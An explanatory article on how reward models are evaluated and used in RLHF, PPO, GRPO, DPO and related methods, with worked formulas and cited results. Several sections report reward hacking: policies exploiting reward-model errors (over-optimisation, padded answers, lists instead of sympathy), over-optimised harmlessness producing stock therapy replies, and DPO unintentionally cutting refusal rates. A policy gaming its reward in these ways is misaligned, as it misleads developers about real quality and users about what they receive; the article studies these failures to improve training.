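Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better response the higher score. RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for this. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. Five areas cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these areas the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. A sixth area, ties, uses questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color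 of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer.

The new benchmark predicts well how reward models perform in one of their uses, best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes several responses, here 16, and the reward model picks the one to show. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results was 0.87.

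The benchmark score is a much weaker guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same SFT model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some with higher scores barely helped. These had a different lineage from the policy. For example, some started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, while the policy was a Tulu model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained from the same Llama base. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the top reward model itself.

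One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy doesn't measure the size of score gaps. For example, if a policy nearly always writes response A or B and almost never C, a reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0 may rank all three correctly yet provide almost no training signal, because the policy's usual responses score about the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance in the scores of a policy's likely responses makes learning slow, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The same reward model could work well for a policy that often writes C. Some of their proofs use a simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

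Reinforcement learning also exploits a reward model's errors, including ones that no benchmark contains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to this exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score, and that larger reward models gave better results in chat. Benchmarks that test reward models on individual users' tastes also predict training results poorly. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the correlation between reward models' ranking on the new benchmark and their ranking after PPO was only 0.37. For two older benchmarks, it was 0.03 and 0.14.

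### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model keeps its output vocabulary, so it can still write text. It reads a prompt with two responses, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict, such as "A". Writing the assessment first lets it check a calculation or compare the responses with the instructions before giving the verdict.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, measured how much written reflection improves a reward model's accuracy. Their 14-billion-parameter model first gives a verdict in a single token, then can reflect and give a final verdict. Always reflecting raised accuracy by 2.3 points on RewardBench, 9.4 on RM-Bench and 6.4 on JudgeBench, compared with a version that gave only the one-token verdict. The drawback is the extra computation, as some generative reward models write around 1,000 tokens per comparison. The model's first verdict was more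 likely to be right when it was much more probable than the alternative. Reflecting only when the first verdict was less than about 150 times as probable as the other kept most of the gain, with an average accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 82.9% when the model always reflected.

A written judgement also lets researchers check whether the reward model has a good reason for its verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because that response has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

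Lai and colleagues used two generative reward models to train separate copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. On one benchmark, the reward model used in the collapsed run had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38). When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. However, the study tested only a handful of reward models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

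Rewarding a generative reward model only for correct verdicts can make its reasoning worse. In one model, this training raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only one.

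### Labels written by AI

A language model can also replace the human labellers. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose between pairs of responses according to written principles, and trained a preference model on its choices. They used these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Researchers call the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI labels are fast and cheap, and developers can relabel a whole dataset when they change the principles.

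In *R-Align*, versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude acting as judges agreed with human preferences 76% to 80% of the time on one dataset and 63% to 70% on another. These rates are close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, although the prompts and responses were different. On the second dataset, the newer Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people less often (62.7%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro did (69.8%).

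Human and AI judges with similar agreement rates can still make different errors. Forty people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a single AI judge may make the same mistake throughout a dataset. For example, language models tend to favor their own writing. Using several judges helps if their errors differ. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models check each response separately and kept a label only when both agreed. For tasks with clear requirements, developers can also use rubrics or automatic checks.

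Using AI labels still leaves open whose preferences count. Someone has to write the principles, and the judge's training usually included human preferences, so earlier labellers' choices can carry over into the new data.

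## How does reinforcement learning use the reward model?

Once a reward model exists, training no longer needs a person to judge every response.

### One training step

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, describes the basic loop. For a single prompt, it goes like this:

1. The program draws a prompt from a stored set. Nobody has to write a response or a label for it.
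2. The policy writes a response, sampling one token at a time.
3. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished response and gives one score.
4. The policy and the frozen reference model each compute how probable that response is, and the program subtracts a penalty based on the difference.
5. The program changes the policy's weights to make the response more likely if it did better than expected, and less likely if it did worse.

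The reward after the penalty is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln [ policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]

The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If a response scores 1.5 and is 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 22,000, or about 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.3. A 200-token response reaches that ratio if each token is about 5% more probable under the policy.

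During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT generated 256,000 responses, in 500 batches of 512. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so each came up about eight times.

### One decision, many tokens

Ouyang and colleagues call this setup a bandit environment, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. The policy's whole response counts as one decision and receives one reward, and it has no effect on the next prompt. In a real conversation, a reply affects what the user says next. A clarifying question may help two turns later, but in this setup it receives only the reward model's immediate score.

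The weights still have to change token by token. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the basic update is

change in weights ∝ A × Σₜ ∇ ln policy(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here ∇ ln policy is the direction to change the weights to make a token more likely, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. If A is positive, the update moves the weights in the same direction as SFT on the model's own response. If A is negative, the update makes the response less likely, which SFT cannot do.

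In this basic form, every token in a response gets the same A, whether or not it affected the score. Sampling multiple responses corrects for this. Suppose the policy writes "The bridge opened in 1937", which is correct, and "The bridge opened in 1973", which is wrong, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The updates for "The bridge opened in" cancel, so only the years get a net update. In longer responses, the updates cancel much less exactly, so the method needs many samples.

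The KL penalty is easier to divide among tokens than the reward model's score, because each token has its own probability ratio. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token gets its own penalty and the last token also gets the reward model's score.

### The best possible policy

Over all prompts, training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

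This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, write the objective as a sum over responses:

Σ_y policy(y) × [ r(y) − β ln ( policy(y) / reference(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × Σ_y policy(y) × ln [ policy(y) / ( reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The products reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so divide each by their sum, Z. This gives a proper probability distribution, best(y), and the objective becomes

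β ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best)

The policy has no effect on Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals

best(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

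| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

For β = 1, the unscaled values are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table.

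A smaller β means stronger optimisation but makes responses less varied. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the average reward by 0.62, but the policy almost stops giving response B, even though B scores above the reference model's average. Because the reward does not encourage variety, the best policy without the penalty always gives the top-scoring response.

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 73% of labellers prefer the blunt one to the gentle one, then under the Bradley–Terry model the best policy with β = 1 writes them in the same ratio, 73 to 27. With β = 0.25, the blunt one's share rises to 98%. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a score gap of only 0.1 would make the better response 148 times as likely as the other, even though labellers would pick it just 52.5% of the time. A real training run is finite and may stop well short of this.

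Computing the best policy directly is infeasible for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses. Reinforcement learning approximates the best policy by sampling responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for that policy to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### PPO

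Writing responses is slow, so developers want to get several updates out of each batch. After the first update, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated updates on the same data can change the policy far too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by tracking the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises

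min [ ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token with an advantage of +1 has become 30% more probable, ρ × A is 1.3 and the clipped value is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2 and stays there if the probability rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the weight update. If the token has instead become 30% less probable, the minimum is the unclipped value, 0.7, and training can still raise the token's probability.

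Clipping in PPO limits how far the policy moves on one batch. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over the whole run, so InstructGPT's training also used a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

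PPO also needs a value model, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. Its predictions can give different tokens different advantages. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the policy writes a wrong date, the date can get an advantage of −0.4. In practice PPO blends these predictions with the actual reward, and a setting called λ controls the mix. The advantage depends on the next prediction at λ = 0 and on the actual reward at λ = 1.

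The value model is a fourth model to keep in memory, alongside the policy, the reference model and the reward model. InstructGPT's value model had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the value model is often about as large as the policy, and training it to predict well at every token may be hard when only the last token gets a score.

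### RLOO and GRPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that language models don't need most of PPO's additions. PPO's designers were concerned with policies that start out random, which one bad update can ruin. But an SFT model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Reward was also highest with λ = 1, when the value model served only as a baseline. A simpler method without PPO's additions beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset.

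REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method Ahmadian and colleagues prefer, has no value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each one's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, the average reward of the others. Lambert explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the update correct on average, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that response. RLOO did better than PPO and DPO on every dataset and model that Ahmadian and colleagues tried, though the models were small by today's standards, such as Llama 7B.

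Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, also compares responses to one prompt. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in that response. The table shows both calculations for four responses.

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
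| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

The RLOO column is the distance from the group average times 4/3, so the main difference is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards were 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, the RLOO advantages would shrink a hundredfold and the GRPO advantages would stay the same. The division helps when a reward model gives a policy's usual responses nearly equal scores, a situation in which Razin and colleagues found that learning is slow. But if the small differences are noise in the reward model, GRPO amplifies that noise.

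GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, so that it doesn't affect the advantages. It also estimates the divergence differently. For a single sampled response, ln(policy/reference) can be negative, even though the divergence never is. GRPO instead uses

reference/policy − ln(reference/policy) − 1

which is never negative and has the same average. In the earlier example, where training moved a polite reply from 0.5 to 0.9 and a curt one from 0.5 to 0.1, the log ratio is 0.59 for the polite reply and −1.61 for the curt one. GRPO's formula gives 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, both pairs average 0.368, the true divergence.

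Generating the extra responses takes time, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports using GRPO on a much larger model. Whether GRPO needs a reward model depends on the task, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that needs none. *DeepSeekMath* used one, while later work on reasoning often takes the reward from an automatic check.

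### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so they added some pretraining back in. They called the method PPO-ptx, and it maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln ( policy(y | x) / SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of ln policy(z)

where SFT is the reference model and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The added term is ordinary next-token prediction. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response in the reinforcement learning. The name "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained this way.

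The KL penalty compares the policy with the SFT model on responses to customers' prompts, while the new pretraining term covers webpages and books that may be very different from those prompts.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that during training at Anthropic, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They explain that a small change in the policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the divergence in proportion to its square. For example, if a policy starts with a 0.5 probability of giving a polite reply, moving to 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.005. Moving to 0.60 doubles the gain in reward but gives a divergence of 0.020, which is four times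 as large.

That reward came from the same reward model used to train the policy. To check it, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. The two models' scores agreed early in training. Later, the score from the model used in training rose increasingly above the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors, which is called over-optimisation. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit.

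Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had over-optimised for harmlessness, which a policy can achieve with a stock reply, and under-optimised for helpfulness.

Measuring the effect precisely would require people to judge huge numbers of responses, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labels, they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave the policy's responses.

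The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b ln d)

best-of-N sampling: d × (a − b d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

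For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, and b fell as the proxy got larger. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

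Gao and colleagues think two effects are at work, the first of which is noise. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, choosing the highest-scoring answers partly selects for lucky errors. When the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in the score is real. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, more optimisation never makes the answers worse. The fall in quality probably comes from the second effect, which is that the policy produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones.

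The experiment used a gold model in place of people, so it did not capture how labellers' choices differ from what they really want. It also did not test any policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for such a policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the curves for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

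Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. Their theory treats training as choosing among many candidates of random quality. A divergence of K lets a policy pick roughly the best of e^K responses, and for normally distributed quality the expected gain grows with the square root of K. But M comparisons can only identify the best of a limited number of candidates. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to

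√ min(ln M, K)

By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation for noise-free labels. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They also picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

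### What the KL penalty does and does not prevent

The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the SFT model might have produced. Reward models learn mostly from such responses, so their scores for them are more reliable. The penalty also helps keep the text fluent by penalising each token that the SFT model would be unlikely to produce. Ahmadian and colleagues say that without the penalty, optimisation makes a model's text less coherent.

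But the penalty can't tell a good change from a bad one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the formula for the best policy to show why. The ratio between two outputs is

best(A) / best(B) = [ reference(A) / reference(B) ] × exp[ (r(A) − r(B)) / β ]

If the reference model assigns equal probability to a concise answer and a padded one, the first factor is 1, and only the reward scores determine which answer the policy favors. If the reward model wrongly scores the padded answer higher, the policy will be more likely to produce it. A larger β reduces the effect of this error, but it reduces the effect of correct scores just as much.

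When β is small, the best policy can often write responses that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model would write a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model gives every other response a score of 0. At β = 0.02, the best policy writes that response half the time if the response scores 0.28. At β = 1, the score would need to be 13.8.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, because it grows with the probability ratio rather than the ratio's logarithm. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

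Studies differ on how much the KL penalty helps. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty did no more than early stopping would have. They caution that this may depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues used a β of just 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning without any such restraint usually improved only modestly on the SFT model, and adding a KL penalty worked decently well. PPO may explain part of the disagreement, since Gao and Bai both used it and it already slows the policy's drift. In most cases, the best results in the 2026 paper came from dropping the KL penalty and discouraging large gradients instead, which favors policies whose reward changes little when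 their weights change slightly.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and use them to update the reward model, which can correct the errors the policy has begun to exploit. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of this in which the current policy also becomes the new reference model. This resets the penalty to zero, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy can move in total from the original SFT model.

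Lambert reports that many developers turn off the KL penalty when an automatic check supplies the reward, as in mathematics. A correct check leaves the model less to exploit, but part of the reward can still be easier to get than the rest. In the gradient regularisation paper, a small model trained without restraint on school mathematics problems focused too much on a reward for formatting and got fewer answers right as a result.

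## Can a model learn from comparisons without a reward model?

PPO needs up to four models in memory and samples new responses throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with a loss very similar to the one used to train a reward model.

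### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the best policy for a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β:

best(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues went the other way and asked which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β ln [ best(y | x) / reference(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

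The last term is infeasible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), and it cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β ln [ best(A | x) / reference(A | x) ] − β ln [ best(B | x) / reference(B | x) ]

The earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 confirms this. With β = 1, the best policy changed the probabilities of the three responses from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is below the true reward by ln Z, which is 1.03, so the differences between them exactly match the differences between the rewards.

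The last step is to put the policy in training in place of the best policy and use the usual loss for a comparison:

loss = −ln σ( β ln [ policy(chosen | x) / reference(chosen | x) ] − β ln [ policy(rejected | x) / reference(rejected | x) ] )

The implicit reward, β ln(policy/reference), replaces a reward model's score and comes from the policy's own probabilities. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, provided the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite scores. The proof applies to ideal solutions, and real training runs can produce different policies.

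### What one update does

For one pair, DPO changes the weights in the direction

β × σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen ) × [ ∇ ln policy(chosen | x) − ∇ ln policy(rejected | x) ]

The bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ factor is the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order get larger updates. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's text could degenerate. The β in front scales the whole update.

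Suppose the policy assigns the chosen response a log probability 0.5 higher than the reference model does, and the rejected response a log probability 0.5 lower. If β is 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.05 and −0.05, which differ by 0.1. Since σ(0.1) is 0.525, the loss is −ln 0.525, or 0.64. It was 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical. The table shows other gaps in log probability, measured relative to the reference model.

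| Gap, chosen minus rejected | Loss | σ factor |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a gap of 10, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. The updates balance at this gap if 73% of labellers prefer the chosen response.

### Why chosen responses can become less likely

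The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of the chosen response in the example had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected one by 2, the loss would still be 0.64, even though the chosen response would be 63% less likely than before.

This often happens. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log probability of both chosen and rejected test responses fell during DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the same tendency. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so other responses must become more likely, and nobody may have compared those. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can minimise the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

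The fall is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the probability can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained models with one-token answers on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

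| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other forms of "No", but also "Yes" |

Their explanation is that the two answers in a pair can be too similar. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in the hidden state measures how negative the answer should be. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the score of "No" and 2 to the score of "Never", and takes 1 from the score of "Yes". To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower this number. Lowering it by 1 takes 2 from the score of "Never" and 1 from the score of "No", but adds 1 to the score of "Yes".

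The same thing happened with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then used the model's hidden states to score how similar the two responses in each pair were. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

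Training on many pairs can add to the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but it also made other responses with similar meanings more likely. The paper suggests that this effect of one pair on another may be one reason chosen responses lose probability, though the single-prompt experiments show that it isn't the only one.

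### IPO, KTO and ORPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap a fixed target. Under DPO, a larger gap always means a lower loss, so if every label for a pair agrees, the best gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that β then loses its effect, because the best policy never writes the rejected response at any β. Labels can easily agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label can't show disagreement. In RLHF, the reward model reduces this problem somewhat because in practice it underfits such labels and gives finite scores.

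For each pair, IPO's loss is proportional to

( gap − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and a gap of 10 gets the same loss as a gap of 0. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best policy always writes the first one, while IPO's writes it 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO gives near ties and clear wins the same target, so it pushes too hard on near ties and too little on clear wins. IPO doesn't stop chosen responses from losing probability either, since its loss also depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues saw similar falls with it.

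Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. In its default form the loss is

good response: 1 − σ( β × ( ln [ policy/reference ] − z ) )

bad response: 1 − σ( β × ( z − ln [ policy/reference ] ) )

Here z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It serves as a reference point, an idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from such a point. A good response has to gain more than z, so a crude change that also raises the divergence makes little progress. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch, which avoids generating text.

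KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles the examples the model gets most wrong. When the implicit reward difference is −5, the σ factor in DPO's gradient is 0.99, close to its maximum. When a good response is equally far below KTO's reference point, the corresponding factor is only 0.007, so the example barely changes the model. This helps if the label is wrong, but the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are labeled correctly.

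In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though the researchers had split the preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. In another test, KTO used one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its win rate was 63% and DPO's was 60%, each with a margin of about 4 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

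Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, first fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone and found that the rejected ones became more likely too. Their remedy was to add a penalty to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss − λ × ln σ( ln [ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] )

The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and their ratio is 1.5. The SFT loss is then 0.69 and the penalty is 0.51. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so most of the loss is still ordinary SFT loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

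Their ORPO version of Mistral 7B won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to judge responses to general instructions. Zephyr β, which started from the same base model and went through SFT and DPO, won 11.0%. The two models were trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the losses alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the methods using the same SFT model and preference data, and found that ORPO did worse than DPO on school mathematics problems. The model solved 39.0% of the problems before preference training, 53.5% after KTO, 40.0% after DPO and 36.5% after ORPO. Starting from an SFT model may have put ORPO at a disadvantage, because it was designed to start from a base model.

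### Fixed pairs and fresh responses

DPO can learn from responses written by any model, so developers can reuse public datasets. But those datasets may include mistakes that the policy never makes and omit some that it does make. The mismatch can grow as training changes the policy. Developers can reduce it by having the policy write some or all of the responses.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When a judge or reward model is needed |
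|---|---|---|
| DPO on an existing dataset | Often other models | Before training, if at all |
| DPO on a new batch | The policy, before training | Once per batch |
| Online DPO | The policy, at every step | At every step |
| PPO | The policy, at every step | At every step |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO. At each step, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become the chosen and rejected responses for an ordinary DPO update. Online DPO needs no value model, but unlike ordinary DPO, it needs a reward model, whose errors the policy may exploit.

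According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), fully online training can be much more expensive because it requires frequent judgements. Following a 2024 recipe by Lambert and colleagues, the paper instead mixes existing data with one batch of responses generated by the policy before training.

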